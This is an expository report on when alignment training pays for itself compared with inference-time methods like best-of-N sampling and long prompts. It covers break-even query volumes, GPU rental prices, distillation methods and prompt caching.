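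A trained behavior can also last less time than the model version it belongs to. OpenAI launched GPT-5.3 Instant on March 3, 2026, and updated it on March 16 to reduce teaser-style phrases such as "If you want…". On April 29, 2025, OpenAI withdrew a four-day-old update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too agreeable. A $1 million training project whose results were used for only four days would need 58 million queries a day to recover its cost.

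Growing traffic makes it easier to recover the cost of training. Pichai said that daily requests to the Gemini app had grown more than sevenfold in a year, while users had only slightly more than doubled. At a steady sevenfold annual rate, traffic would multiply by about 2.5 in 174 days. A service that started with 810,000 queries a day would recover a $1 million training cost in that time, whereas a service with constant traffic would need 1.3 million queries a day. If the first service's developer trains the model expecting this growth and traffic rises more slowly, the savings won't cover the training cost within the 174 days.

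### What carries over to the next version

When a developer replaces a model, it can reuse some of what it paid for, including prompts, human comparisons, written rules for annotators, test questions and training software. It can also reuse the reward model, which scores finished text and doesn't need access to the policy's weights.

Some preference data loses value as models improve. Annotators may have compared two weak answers to a question about warfarin, while a newer model usually answers it well and makes subtler mistakes. A reward model trained on the old comparisons may be poor at ranking the newer model's answers. Teams that train on their model's own answers, as Li and colleagues did for TPO's DPO baseline, also have to generate new answers for each new model.

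The developer has to repeat the training run for each new model. A low-rank adapter adjusts one particular set of weights, so it may work badly on a retrained model and won't fit one with differently sized matrices. The developer also has to repeat the safety tests and probably part of the search for good settings.

Let R be the part of the fixed cost that carries over and V the part the developer pays again for every version. If k versions get equal traffic, the break-even volume for each is

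(R / k + V) / extra cost per query

Suppose $600,000 of the $1 million carries over and $400,000 doesn't.

| Versions that share the reusable work | Fixed cost per version | Break-even volume per version | Queries per day over 174 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 million | 232 million | 1.3 million |
| 3 | $600,000 | 139 million | 800,000 |
| 10 | $460,000 | 107 million | 610,000 |

Each version must still recover its own $400,000, which takes about 93 million queries, however many versions share the work. Spreading R over future versions assumes the developer will release them. If the developer cancels the product after the first version, that version has to recover the whole $1 million.

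R and V, like F, exclude costs that best-of-16 would also incur, including some of the testing for each new version. OpenAI advises API customers who switch models to send representative requests to both the old and the new one, then compare the outputs, speed and cost. That advice applies whether or not the customer has trained anything.

### What splits the traffic

A popular service may divide its users among many models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* states that, as of late October 2026, people on the free and cheapest plans got GPT-5.6 Luna. Most other subscribers got GPT-6 Sol by default but could stay on GPT-5.6 Sol, and those with access to the Pro setting could use GPT-6 Astra.

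If every model needs its own training run, the service needs more traffic to recover the cost of training. With the $600,000 and $400,000 split above, five models would cost $2.6 million and need about 600 million queries in total, or 3.5 million a day over 174 days. Each model would also need enough traffic to recover its own $400,000.

Smaller models need more queries to break even unless the fixed cost falls as well. For an 8-billion-parameter policy with a reward model of the same size, best-of-16 adds only 0.38 PFLOP per query, so a $1 million fixed cost would take about 800 million queries to recover. Training would cost less than for a 70-billion-parameter model, but data, testing and staff might cost nearly as much.

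For rare behaviors, too, the calculation should count only the queries on which the system would run the inference-time method. Suppose a chatbot gets a billion queries a day, but only one in a thousand is about drug interactions. If a cheap filter could pick those out reliably, best-of-16 would run on a million queries a day. Not counting the cost of the filter, training in better answers for $1 million would then take 232 days to pay for itself, which is longer than GPT-5.5 lasted in ChatGPT.

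Customer-specific rules create the same problem for companies that sell assistants to other businesses. If a provider has 1,000 customers, each sending 10,000 queries a day, a behavior they all want applies to 10 million queries a day, and a $1 million training project pays for itself in 23 days. But a rule that only one customer wants, such as never discussing competitors' prices, applies to at most 1.74 million queries in 174 days. Running best-of-16 on all of them would cost about $7,500, so training is worthwhile only if it costs less than that.

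The provider would probably do better to train the model once to follow standing instructions and put each customer's rule in the prompt. A 200-token rule adds 0.028 PFLOP to each query in the running example. At 20% utilization, the added compute would cost about $160 over the same 174 days, or less if the system caches the rule. This works only if the model follows the rule reliably.

Individual preferences leave even less to spend on training. A person who asks ten questions a day will ask 1,740 in 174 days, and best-of-16 would add about $7.50 to the cost of answering them. The training compute could fit within that budget, since DPO on 100 preference pairs would take about 112 PFLOP and cost 18 cents at 40% utilization. But $7.50 would buy only about three minutes of the $25,000-a-month engineer's time, so the whole process, including testing, would have to run automatically.

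Cheaper inference-time methods make separate training even harder to justify. An 8-billion-parameter one-pass scorer of the kind Xu and colleagues used would add about 9 cents over those 1,740 queries, and 200 tokens of written preferences in the prompt would add 16 cents. Training makes more sense if thousands of people want nearly the same thing, because the developer can then spread its cost over all their queries.

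### When a small deployer should not train

For a company that runs one assistant, the most it should spend on training is

queries per day × days served × extra cost per query

A company with 10,000 queries a day could justify spending about $7,500 on alignment training if it kept the model for 174 days, or $31,000 if it kept it for two years. A company that controls its own copy of an open-weight model, one whose weights are public, can choose the longer period because it doesn't have to replace the model when the developer releases a new one.

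Even these limits may be too high if the company rents chips by the day. A 70-billion-parameter policy and an 8-billion-parameter reward model need about 156 gigabytes for their weights, so the company might rent three H100s with 80 gigabytes each. Running them around the clock costs $169 a day for 72 GPU-hours. At 20% utilization, 10,000 ordinary answers would use only 2 of those hours, and best-of-16 would use about 20. As long as the queries don't all arrive at once, the company could switch to best-of-16 without renting another chip, so the switch would cost nothing extra and training would never pay for itself. A service with few queries may have lower utilization, but best-of-16 would fit until utilization fell to about 6%.

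Extra answers can cost much more for a company that buys them through an API. Releasebot lists a price of $5 per million output tokens for GPT-6.1 Terra, one of OpenAI's models. At that price, fifteen extra answers of 500 tokens would cost 3.75 cents per query, nearly nine times the figure used in the volume table. At 10,000 queries a day, that comes to about $137,000 a year before scoring, compared with $27,000 for best-of-4. A company with bills like these might have reason to train, especially for a narrow task where it already has the data.

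OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning option. Since May 7, 2026, organizations that had never fine-tuned a model on the platform have been unable to start. On July 2, OpenAI extended the restriction to those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. From January 6, 2027, active customers will also be unable to start new training jobs. They can keep using their existing fine-tuned models until OpenAI shuts down the underlying base models.

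That dependence puts the customer's fixed cost at risk. In a forum discussion titled *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, one developer worried that the money spent on fine-tuning GPT-4.1 mini would be lost when OpenAI withdrew the base model. On October 14, 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini would shut down on January 14, 2027. It gave three months' notice, although its stated minimum for generally available models is six. A customer who finished training the day before the announcement could have used the model for about 93 days, or 930,000 queries at 10,000 a day.

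A small company can still fine-tune an open-weight model, and a modest project may be worth the money. The fixed cost might be $5,000 if the project uses AI-generated ratings, an adapter and a few days of staff time. If the company would otherwise have to rent extra chips for best-of-16 at the volume table's prices, it would recover the $5,000 after about 1.2 million queries. That would take 116 days at 10,000 queries a day, or more than three years at 1,000 a day.

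## How hardware prices move the break-even point

If computation were the only cost, the price of a GPU-hour would not affect the break-even volume at all. Suppose training takes g GPU-hours, an inference-time method adds h GPU-hours to each query, and every GPU-hour costs p. Then

Q* = (g × p) / (h × p) = g / h

The DPO run in the running example takes about 50 GPU-hours. Best-of-16 adds 0.00183 GPU-hours per query, which is 6.6 seconds on one H100 at 20% utilization. The run breaks even after about 27,000 queries, whether an H100 rents for $1 or $10 an hour.

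### People and data don't get dearer with chips

Most training projects also spend money on staff, data and testing. Let L be that part of the fixed cost, again leaving out anything the inference-time method would need too. The break-even volume becomes

Q* = (L + g × p) / (h × p) = L / (h × p) + g / h

Only the term L / (h × p) depends on the chip price. When chips get more expensive, each query's extra samples cost more but the engineers' salaries stay the same, so the developer recovers L after fewer queries. Higher chip prices therefore favor training over inference-time methods.

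According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, the price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. If L is $1 million, as in the earlier volume example, this increase lowers L / (h × p) from about 321 million queries to 232 million.

The training computation adds the same number of queries to the break-even point at both hardware prices. The DPO run adds only 27,000, but a run as large as Olmo 3.1's extra reinforcement learning, at 112,896 GPU-hours, would add about 62 million. Between the two prices, the break-even point would then fall from 382 million queries to 294 million, a drop of 23% instead of 28%. Hardware prices therefore affect the break-even point less when computation takes up more of the budget.

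### Contract prices and list prices

SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, gets its contract prices by surveying more than 100 buyers and sellers and checks them against actual deals. It argues that posted prices are a poor guide because most rentals run for six months or longer at privately negotiated rates. Posted prices often change only after contract prices do.

The table shows how much the choice of price matters. The contract figures are midpoints of the ranges in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. The October figures come from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), and the November medians come from Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*.

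| H100 price | Date | Per hour | Queries to recover L = $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year contract | First half of 2023 | $3.05 | 179 million |
| One-year contract | October 2025 | $1.70 | 321 million |
| One-year contract | March 2026 | $2.35 | 232 million |
| One-year contract | April 2026 | $2.40 | 227 million |
| Completed rentals, smaller clouds | October 2026 | $2.74 | 199 million |
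| Posted, reserved | November 2026 | $3.26 | 167 million |
| Posted, on demand | October 2026 | $3.53 | 154 million |
| Posted, on demand | November 2026 | $3.92 | 139 million |

The rise from $2.40 in April to $3.92 in November mostly reflects a switch from contract prices to posted ones, so these rows don't form a single series. Posted on-demand rates also ranged from $1.99 an hour at Runpod to $12.29 at Microsoft Azure in the October 2026 update of IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025). But several providers had raised their list prices since August, so prices did keep rising after the spring.

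The size of the rental price increase is less certain. TrendForce's *NVIDIA H100 Rentals in China Reportedly Up 20%–30% as Token Demand Surges* gives a more moderate estimate of 20% to 30%, from sources in the Chinese press. That increase, from $1.70, would put the break-even volume at 247 to 267 million queries instead of 232 million.

Short-term prices can also jump. The trading platform Ornn's H100 rental price rose from $2.69 to $3.28 in the month to September 7, according to 정 (2026) in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. That alone would lower the break-even volume from 203 million to 166 million queries. A developer should use the price it will pay, which for steady traffic is usually a contract price.

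### Training now, queries later

The formula so far uses a single hardware price, but the developer pays for training at the start and for extra samples over months or years. If chips get cheaper over that time, each later query recovers less of the fixed cost. Discounting has the same effect, because a dollar saved next year is worth less than a dollar spent today.

Suppose traffic is steady and the price falls by a fraction d each year. With a yearly discount rate r, the value today of avoiding one query's extra computation shrinks at the continuous rate

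k = −ln(1 − d) + ln(1 + r)

After T years, the savings from training, in today's money, add up to

first-year extra cost at today's price × (1 − e^(−kT)) / k

Let T₀ be the number of years to break even at a constant price with no discounting. Setting the savings equal to the fixed cost gives

T* = −ln(1 − k × T₀) / k

If k × T₀ is 1 or more, there is no break-even point, because the savings shrink too fast to add up to the fixed cost.

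Between the first half of 2023 and October 2025, the one-year contract price fell by roughly 20% a year. A 10% discount rate is reasonable for a small company. Hindustan Times' *AI compute is the new oil—and needs a new market* reports that many smaller firms that buy and rent out computing capacity pay double-digit interest. The table applies these rates to the $1 million project at $2.35 an hour and adds a case in which prices rise by 40% a year.

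| Queries per day | Constant price | Price rises 40% a year | Price falls 20% a year | Falls 20%, with 10% discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 232 days | 210 days | 250 days | 259 days |
| 300,000 | 2.1 years | 1.6 years | 2.9 years | 3.5 years |
| 100,000 | 6.4 years | 3.4 years | Never | Never |

At 100,000 queries a day, best-of-16 costs about $157,000 extra a year at today's price. If prices fall by 20% every year, the total extra cost approaches $705,000 and never reaches $1 million.

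Price changes matter much less over the life of one model version. If prices fell 20% a year during GPT-5.5's 174 days in ChatGPT, the traffic needed to recover $1 million would rise only from 1.33 million to 1.41 million queries a day.

Long leases hint at where the market expects rents to go. In October 2026, a provider in eastern China asked 84,000 yuan a month for each H100 server on a five-year lease, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates*. A one-year lease in the northwest cost 87,000 yuan a month, about 4% more. If both sides had expected rents to fall by 20% a year, the five-year rate should have been about a third below the one-year rate. This is weak evidence, because it is a single asking price for a deal that had not closed, but it doesn't suggest that sellers expected a steep fall.

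A developer who signs a long lease knows its price in advance but doesn't benefit if the market drops. Futures contracts could eventually become another way to fix the price. Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?* reports that the exchange operator CME had planned to list H100 and B200 futures on October 5, 2026, but postponed the launch and still lacked regulatory approval.

### Cheaper tokens from dearer chips

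Reports of sharply falling AI prices seem to contradict this. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the price of reaching a given benchmark score with a language model had been falling by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the task. *The Price of Progress* (2025), from the research group MIT FutureTech, estimated a factor of 5 to 10 per year and attributed a factor of about 3 to better algorithms.

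Both studies measured what buyers pay for a given quality of output, while the rental figures measure the hourly cost of a chip. The price of an answer depends on that hourly cost, the number of GPU-hours the answer takes and the seller's profit margin. The GPU-hours can fall because a smaller model may match last year's larger one, and because newer chips and software produce more tokens per hour. SemiAnalysis reports that Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, generate 30 times as many tokens per second on demanding work as the H100's generation did a year earlier. In September 2026, the Blackwell B200 rented for about twice as much as an H100. If the 30-fold gain is per chip, each token became about 15 times cheaper to generate even as rents rose.

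These improvements reduce h in the break-even formula. If the GPU-hours per query fell to a third in a year while the hourly price rose from $1.70 to $2.35, the extra cost per query would fall by 54%. The number of queries needed to recover $1 million would more than double, from 321 million to about 700 million. Training can therefore become harder to justify even in a year when GPU rental prices rise.

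But a developer doesn't automatically get all of this improvement. The benchmark comparisons assume buyers can switch to a newer, smaller model whenever one appears. A model that stays in service can become cheaper to run through faster chips and better serving software, but it still needs as many operations per token as before. Switching to someone else's smaller model would mean training the behavior in again.

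More efficient computation usually makes training cheaper too. If g and h both fall to a third, g / h stays the same and only L / (h × p) grows.

### When training and serving pay different prices

A GPU-hour of training and a GPU-hour of serving may not cost the same. With separate prices, the formula is

Q* = L / (h × p_serving) + (g / h) × (p_training / p_serving)

Even at equal hourly prices, training and inference can perform different amounts of computation per GPU-hour. If DPO reaches 40% utilization, while best-of-16 generates text at 10% and scores it at 40%, the DPO run breaks even after about 16,000 queries when counted in GPU-hours, compared with 55,000 when counted in operations. Reinforcement learning doesn't get this advantage because it also consists mostly of generating text. The GRPO run from the cost table breaks even after about 281,000 queries when counted in operations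 and 329,000 in GPU-hours.

The best chip for training may also differ from the best one for serving. SemiAnalysis notes that large models with many specialized parts run best on the newest systems, while the older H100 can offer the best value for training. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that put the 2026 rise in rents at 35% for the H100 and 120% for the B200. After those increases, a developer that trained on H100s and served on B200s would have needed 55% fewer queries to recover L and 39% fewer to recover the cost of the training computation.

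Multi-year rents for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips then fell by 30% to 40% within weeks, according to a report by The Information summarized in 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026). New US export rules were one cause. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* describes Asian data centers trying to sell Americans the capacity they had meant for Chinese customers. If the serving price fell by 35%, recovering L would take 54% more queries.

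Some prices rose. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reported that the H100's rental price increased in the last week of November. SpaceX cut its rates for small Blackwell clusters from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, but Elon Musk said that large training clusters were still getting more expensive. If training prices rise while serving prices fall, both changes raise the break-even point.

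Training can also use spare capacity, which cloud companies sell at a discount on the condition that they can take it back at short notice. A training run that saves its progress can stop and restart, but a user asking about warfarin needs an answer promptly. Sarı puts the typical discount at 46% for the group of chips that includes the H100. Renting at that discount would cut the number of queries needed to recover the cost of the training computation by 46%, or somewhat less after counting the cost of interruptions. A company that already rents chips around the clock could also train on them at night at little extra cost.

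Extra samples are also nearly free on an idle chip, but a service must rent enough chips for its busiest hour. If peak traffic is twice the average and the company rents for the peak all day, best-of-16 needs twice as many chips as average traffic would require. Its extra cost doubles from 0.43 to 0.86 cents per query, and the $1 million project breaks even after 116 million queries. The company could avoid that increase by returning single answers at busy times, but users would then get less careful answers at those times.

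In a severe shortage, the rental price no longer measures the cost, because nobody can rent more chips. SemiAnalysis found that on-demand capacity was sold out for every type of GPU in early 2026, and that customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September. In China that September, one leading AI application made free users who reached their limit wait a week and stopped accepting new subscriptions, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 highest price in the Yangtze River Delta rises again*.

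A service in that position has to answer fewer queries in order to write extra samples. For each query, best-of-16 adds as much computation as 9.3 ordinary answers. If each of those answers would have earned 0.25 cents after other expenses (an invented figure), the extra samples cost 2.3 cents per query in lost income, more than five times the rental cost. The number of queries needed to recover L then falls from 232 million to about 43 million.

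Training takes chips away from paying users too. The 50-hour DPO run would displace about 256,000 answers worth $640, which is small beside the $1 million for people and data. A run of 100,000 GPU-hours would displace answers worth about $1.3 million. If the shortage lasted as long as the model did, that run would still need the same 55 million queries to pay for its computation, because lost income would raise the costs of training and inference by the same proportion. If the shortage ended soon after training, the run would need more queries, because the GPU-hours it used would have been worth more than those it saved later.

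## Moving the recurring cost into the weights, wholly or in part

A developer who starts with an inference-time method can later train the model on the method's output, so that it behaves as if the method were still running. This works for best-of-N sampling and for long instructions. A developer can also move only part of the recurring cost into the weights.

### Best-of-N distillation

In the simplest version, the developer runs best-of-N on every prompt in a training set, then fine-tunes the policy model on the selected answers so that it generates only one answer per query at inference. If most of the selected answers to medical questions contain the right warning, the model learns to include it.

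In the running example, applying best-of-16 to 60,000 prompts takes 1.45 PFLOP per prompt, or about 87,000 PFLOP in total. Training on the best answers takes another 25,000, which brings the total to 112,000. Since best-of-16 adds 1.31 PFLOP to each query, training saves compute overall after about 86,000 queries, if the trained model keeps the whole gain. On H100s, the job would take about 220 GPU-hours and cost about $520, mostly for generating the answers.

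A service that runs best-of-16 already generates the winning responses when it answers queries. If its users allow it to train on their conversations, it pays only for the fine-tuning and recovers that cost after about 19,000 queries.

The trained model may keep only part of the gain. If its answers are only as good as those of best-of-4, the developer could have had that quality for 0.27 PFLOP per query, so the fair break-even volume is about 409,000 queries.

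### BOND

*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) tries to keep more of the gain by training the model to match the whole distribution of best-of-N's answers. Its objective is a weighted sum of two Kullback–Leibler divergences between the trained model and best-of-N. The forward divergence averages over best-of-N's answers, and reducing it amounts to fine-tuning on them. The backward divergence averages over the trained model's own answers, and reducing it discourages answers that best-of-N would rarely return.

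The backward part works like reinforcement learning with log u as the reward, where u is the share of the original model's answers that a given answer outscores. Because of the logarithm, improving a bad answer raises the reward more than improving a good one by the same number of percentiles. Moving from the 1st to the 10th percentile raises the reward by 2.3, while moving from the 90th to the 99th raises it by 0.1.

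Sessa and colleagues tested the objective on news summaries with N = 8. Giving the two parts equal weight reduced both divergences. Fine-tuning on the winners alone produced answers that ranked clearly lower, which suggests that this simplest version loses some of the gain.

They also avoid large values of N by repeating the process. Choosing the best of four answers from a model that already writes best-of-4 answers is equivalent to best-of-16 from the original model. Four perfect rounds of best-of-4 distillation would therefore reach best-of-256. In the running example, the four rounds would take about 200,000 PFLOP, compared with 1.35 million for distilling best-of-256 directly.

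The practical version, J-BOND, repeats best-of-2 continuously. It keeps a second copy of the model, the anchor, whose weights slowly follow those of the policy. For each prompt, the policy generates one answer and the anchor generates two. The policy trains on the better anchor answer, and its own answer gets a penalty of log 16 if it scores below both of the anchor's. An answer at the anchor's median scores below both a quarter of the time, so its average penalty is log 2, the same as under the log u reward.

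On Google's Gemma 7B, J-BOND reached higher rewards than REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement-learning method, at the same divergence from the original model. Google used J-BOND to train several released models, including Gemma 1.1. The Gemma experiments compare J-BOND with other training methods, not with best-of-N sampling, so they don't show how much of the gain from sampling the models kept.

### WIND

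J-BOND still has to generate three answers per prompt. Yang, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Faster WIND*, reduce this to two by changing the objective. They show that repeated best-of-N settles at the equilibrium of a game in which two models compete to write the higher-scoring answer. The payoff in that game is the logarithm of a win rate, which is hard to estimate from a few samples. WIND uses the plain win rate instead and looks for a policy that is its own best opponent:

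maximize (win rate against the current policy) − β × (divergence from the original model)

In practice, the policy generates two answers to each prompt, a judge model picks the better one, and training moves the policy's probabilities toward the values the formula implies.

Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct for three rounds of 20,000 prompts on 16 A100s. They compared WIND with a variant of J-BOND and SPPO, another method based on competition between a model's own answers. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 grades two-turn conversations out of 10.

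| Method | GSM8K, round 1 | GSM8K, round 3 | MT-Bench, round 1 | MT-Bench, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | 75.4% | 74.9% | 8.03 | 7.91 |
| J-BOND variant | 76.1% | 76.1% | 7.86 | 7.78 |
| WIND | 75.8% | 77.2% | 7.99 | 8.20 |

Most of the GSM8K differences are about the size of random error, a little over 1 point. SPPO did better than WIND on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Like the Gemma experiments, this comparison is between training methods and doesn't measure how much of best-of-N's gain the trained model keeps.

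The table below gives estimates of the training compute for one pass over 60,000 prompts in the running example. The estimates assume that WIND trains on one answer from each pair and that every method matches best-of-16, which is unproven.

| Method | Answers per prompt | Training PFLOP | Break-even with best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the best of 16 | 16 | 112,000 | 86,000 queries |
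| J-BOND | 3 | 78,000 | 60,000 queries |
| WIND | 2 | 48,000 | 37,000 queries |

These methods cost so little to run that people and testing would dominate the bill, as they did in the $66,000 project.

### Training in the effect of a prompt

Instructions also add compute to every query. A 2,000-token prompt that tells the assistant how to behave adds 0.28 PFLOP, twice the compute of the ordinary answer. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) points out that such a prompt also takes up space in the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once.

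The paper's alternative, context distillation, trains the model to answer as if the prompt were there. One copy of the model, the teacher, sees the instructions and the user's question. Another, the student, sees only the question and learns to give the teacher's answer. Fine-tuning on the text of the prompt would instead teach the model to expect more text like the instructions. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) notes that context distillation avoids the expensive data collection that supervised fine-tuning usually needs.

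In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026), the student writes the answers instead. The teacher receives the instructions, the question and the student's answer, then computes its own probabilities for each token. Training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's, so the student learns from its own mistakes.

They tested prompts for medical exam questions and for a safety task that mostly involved recognizing hateful posts. The table gives accuracy on 500 test questions.

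| Model and task | No prompt | With prompt | Trained on teacher's answers | Trained on own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, medical | 68.4% | 72.2% | 75.2% | 76.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, medical | 59.4% | 66.4% | 71.0% | 76.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, medical | 46.4% | 52.6% | 58.5% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, safety | 70.7% | 75.3% | 77.2% | 79.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, safety | 30.7% | 69.5% | 83.3% | 83.1% |
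| Qwen2.5 7B, safety | 69.1% | 72.7% | 77.0% | 78.1% |

The trained models did better without the prompt than the original models did with it. One likely reason is that they were trained on thousands of questions similar to those in the test. A prompt meant to govern every conversation wouldn't come with such a narrow set of training questions, so a model trained to replace it might do no better than match the original model with the prompt.

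Training took only 50 steps of 128 answers each. In the running example, each answer would take 0.98 PFLOP: 0.14 for the student to read the question and answer it, 0.42 for the teacher to read the prompt, question and answer, and 0.42 for training. The total is about 6,300 PFLOP. A system that processes the prompt on every query would use that much compute on the prompt alone after about 22,000 queries.

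### What prompt caching leaves to save

The system usually doesn't have to reprocess the prompt for every query. If every query starts with the same 2,000 tokens, the system can store their key-value cache once and reuse it. Model providers such as Anthropic and Google sell this as prompt caching. *Generative Prompt Internalization* (2024), which trains fixed prompts into an adapter, cites both companies' versions.

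Caching reduces the extra compute for a 1,000-token query from 0.28 PFLOP to about 0.005, which the model uses to relate each new token to the 2,000 stored ones. The teacher can use the cache during training too, which lowers the training compute to about 4,500 PFLOP, but the break-even volume still rises from about 22,000 queries to about 850,000.

The case for context distillation is much weaker once staff and testing are included. At 40% utilization, reading the prompt costs about 0.046 cents per query, so a $66,000 project would need about 143 million queries to pay for itself without caching, and billions with it.

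Caching works less well for some services. The stored text has to match exactly, so anything that changes, such as the date or the user's name, should come after the fixed instructions. The cache also takes up memory, about 0.66 gigabytes for these 2,000 tokens, and an operator may delete it if the next query is slow to arrive. But a service with so few queries can rarely justify training either. Customers who buy from a provider save only as much as the provider passes on. With a hypothetical discount that cuts the price of cached tokens to a tenth of normal, the customer's break-even volume rises only tenfold.

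Caching also doesn't save the cost of text that the model has to write for each query. In *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022), the teacher works through the problem on a scratchpad before giving its final answer, and the student learns to give that answer directly. Writing 500 scratchpad tokens at 10% utilization costs about as much as reading 2,000 prompt tokens at 40%. Training is therefore easier to justify for a prompt that makes the model write extra text than for one that is merely long.

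A prompt is also easier to change. The developer can edit a sentence and see the effect on the next query, while changing a trained-in instruction takes another training run and more testing. *Learning by Distilling Context* shows that new training can overwrite old instructions, but the developer has to pay for that training with each change.

*Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens* (2023) offers a compromise for services with many different prompts. The developer trains a model once to compress any prompt into a few special tokens, which spreads the training compute over all the prompts. If a 2,000-token prompt shrank to 100 tokens, the compressed prompt would add 0.014 PFLOP per query even without caching.

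### Distilling part of the gain and sampling the rest

Repeated rounds of best-of-N multiply, so a developer can also split the sampling between training and inference. For example, the developer can distill best-of-4 into the model, then run best-of-4 on the result. If the distillation is perfect, users get best-of-16 quality.

| Approach | Training PFLOP | Extra PFLOP per query | Cheapest for |
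|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 on the original model | 0 | 1.31 | Up to 48,000 queries |
| Distill best-of-4, then run best-of-4 | 50,000 | 0.27 | 48,000 to 226,000 queries |
| Distill best-of-16 | 112,000 | 0 | Over 226,000 queries |

The mixture takes less than half the training compute of full distillation but removes almost 80% of the extra compute per query. It becomes less useful as the other fixed costs rise, because a developer who has already paid for staff and testing might as well distill the whole gain.

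### Training a model for the sampling it will get

Ordinary fine-tuning can make it less useful to sample several answers and choose the best, because it rewards the model for getting each answer right on its own, which tends to make the answers similar. Inference-aware fine-tuning instead trains the model to do well under the inference method that will run on each query.

Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Compute Aligned Training*, do this by changing how much each training example counts. Suppose the system will sample N answers and needs at least one to be correct. If the model gets a problem right with probability p, the example's weight is

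N × p × (1 − p)^(N−1) / (1 − (1 − p)^N)

With N = 16, a problem the model solves 1% of the time keeps 93% of its normal weight, while one it solves half the time keeps about 0.02%, because 16 attempts will almost certainly include a correct answer. The weighting adds essentially no computation to a fine-tuning run.

They tested it with Mistral 7B on MATH. The table gives the share of problems for which at least one sampled answer was correct.

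| Training | 1 sample | 16 samples | 32 samples | 64 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 15.8% | 46.3% | 53.7% | 59.8% |
| Trained for 16 samples | 14.5% | 50.9% | 59.8% | 66.2% |
| Trained for 64 samples | 13.5% | 49.4% | 59.3% | 67.6% |

The model trained for 16 samples needed only 32 samples to match the score that ordinary fine-tuning reached with 64. In the running example, going from 64 samples to 32 would save about 2.7 PFLOP per query. But the models trained for multiple samples did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning with a single sample, so a service that drops to one sample at busy times would give users slightly worse answers. The gains for majority voting were smaller, at most 2.3 points with 64 samples, and similar to the random error.

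Reaching these scores also requires the system to pick out a correct answer. In *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2024), at least one of 32 answers from Gemma 2B was correct for 60.0% of MATH problems before fine-tuning, but the scorer chose a correct one for only 26.8%. The paper's method trains the model on the true reward of whichever answer the scorer chooses, so the model can partly adapt to the scorer's mistakes. This raised the two figures to 67.0% and 30.8%. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the share with at least one correct answer among 16 rose from 61.6% to 67.1%.

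The closest test of alignment comes from Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*. Their method changes the reward before ordinary reinforcement learning:

1. Replace each raw reward score with the share of the original model's answers to the same prompt that the answer beats.
2. Transform that share to suit the inference-time method. For best-of-N, for example, it matters most how good the best answers are.
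3. Train the model on the transformed reward.

They tested best-of-N on helpfulness and summarization. For harmlessness, they considered an attacker who keeps asking until the model gives a harmful answer, so only the worst of N answers counts. Across these tests, their method improved win rates by up to 3% to 8% over other training methods.

Training a model against repeated attacks adds nothing to the cost of each query, because the attacker does the sampling. With best-of-N, the developer still pays for the samples and recovers the training cost only if the trained model needs fewer of them.

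### How much to spend on training

Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* gives a general rule for the cheapest mixture. Let T be the total compute for training and I the total for inference over the model's lifetime. Suppose that raising training by β orders of magnitude (factors of ten) lets the developer cut inference by α orders of magnitude without changing quality. Moving a distance t along this tradeoff changes the total to

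T × 10^(βt) + I × 10^(−αt)

If T and I are already the cheapest mixture, a small move in either direction can't lower the total, so its slope at t = 0 must be zero. That gives β × T = α × I, and training's share of the total is

T / (T + I) = α / (α + β)

If ten times as much training cuts inference compute by a factor of 100, then α is 2, β is 1, and training should get two-thirds of the total compute. If training and inference trade off one for one, each should get half.

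Under this rule, with a one-for-one tradeoff, a hundredfold increase in queries justifies ten times as much training compute and a tenth of the inference compute per query. Total inference compute then also rises tenfold.

Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) measured such tradeoffs in *Trading off compute in training and inference*. For repeated sampling when answers are expensive to check, they found that up to 1 order of magnitude of training compute could replace about 1.45 orders of magnitude of inference compute. When answers are cheap to check, as with code that has automatic tests, 3 orders of magnitude of training compute could replace 6 of inference compute. Applying the rule to these figures puts training at 59% and 67% of the total, respectively. These shares are only rough, because the rule depends on the rate of exchange near the developer's current choice and the measurements cover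 the whole range.

Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, worked out a more specific case: how large a model to pretrain when the developer knows how much people will use it. The Chinchilla scaling laws predict a model's loss, its average error in predicting text, from its number of parameters and training tokens. They had mostly served to find the best model for a fixed training budget. Sardana and colleagues instead fix the loss and minimize

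6 × parameters × training tokens + 2 × parameters × inference tokens

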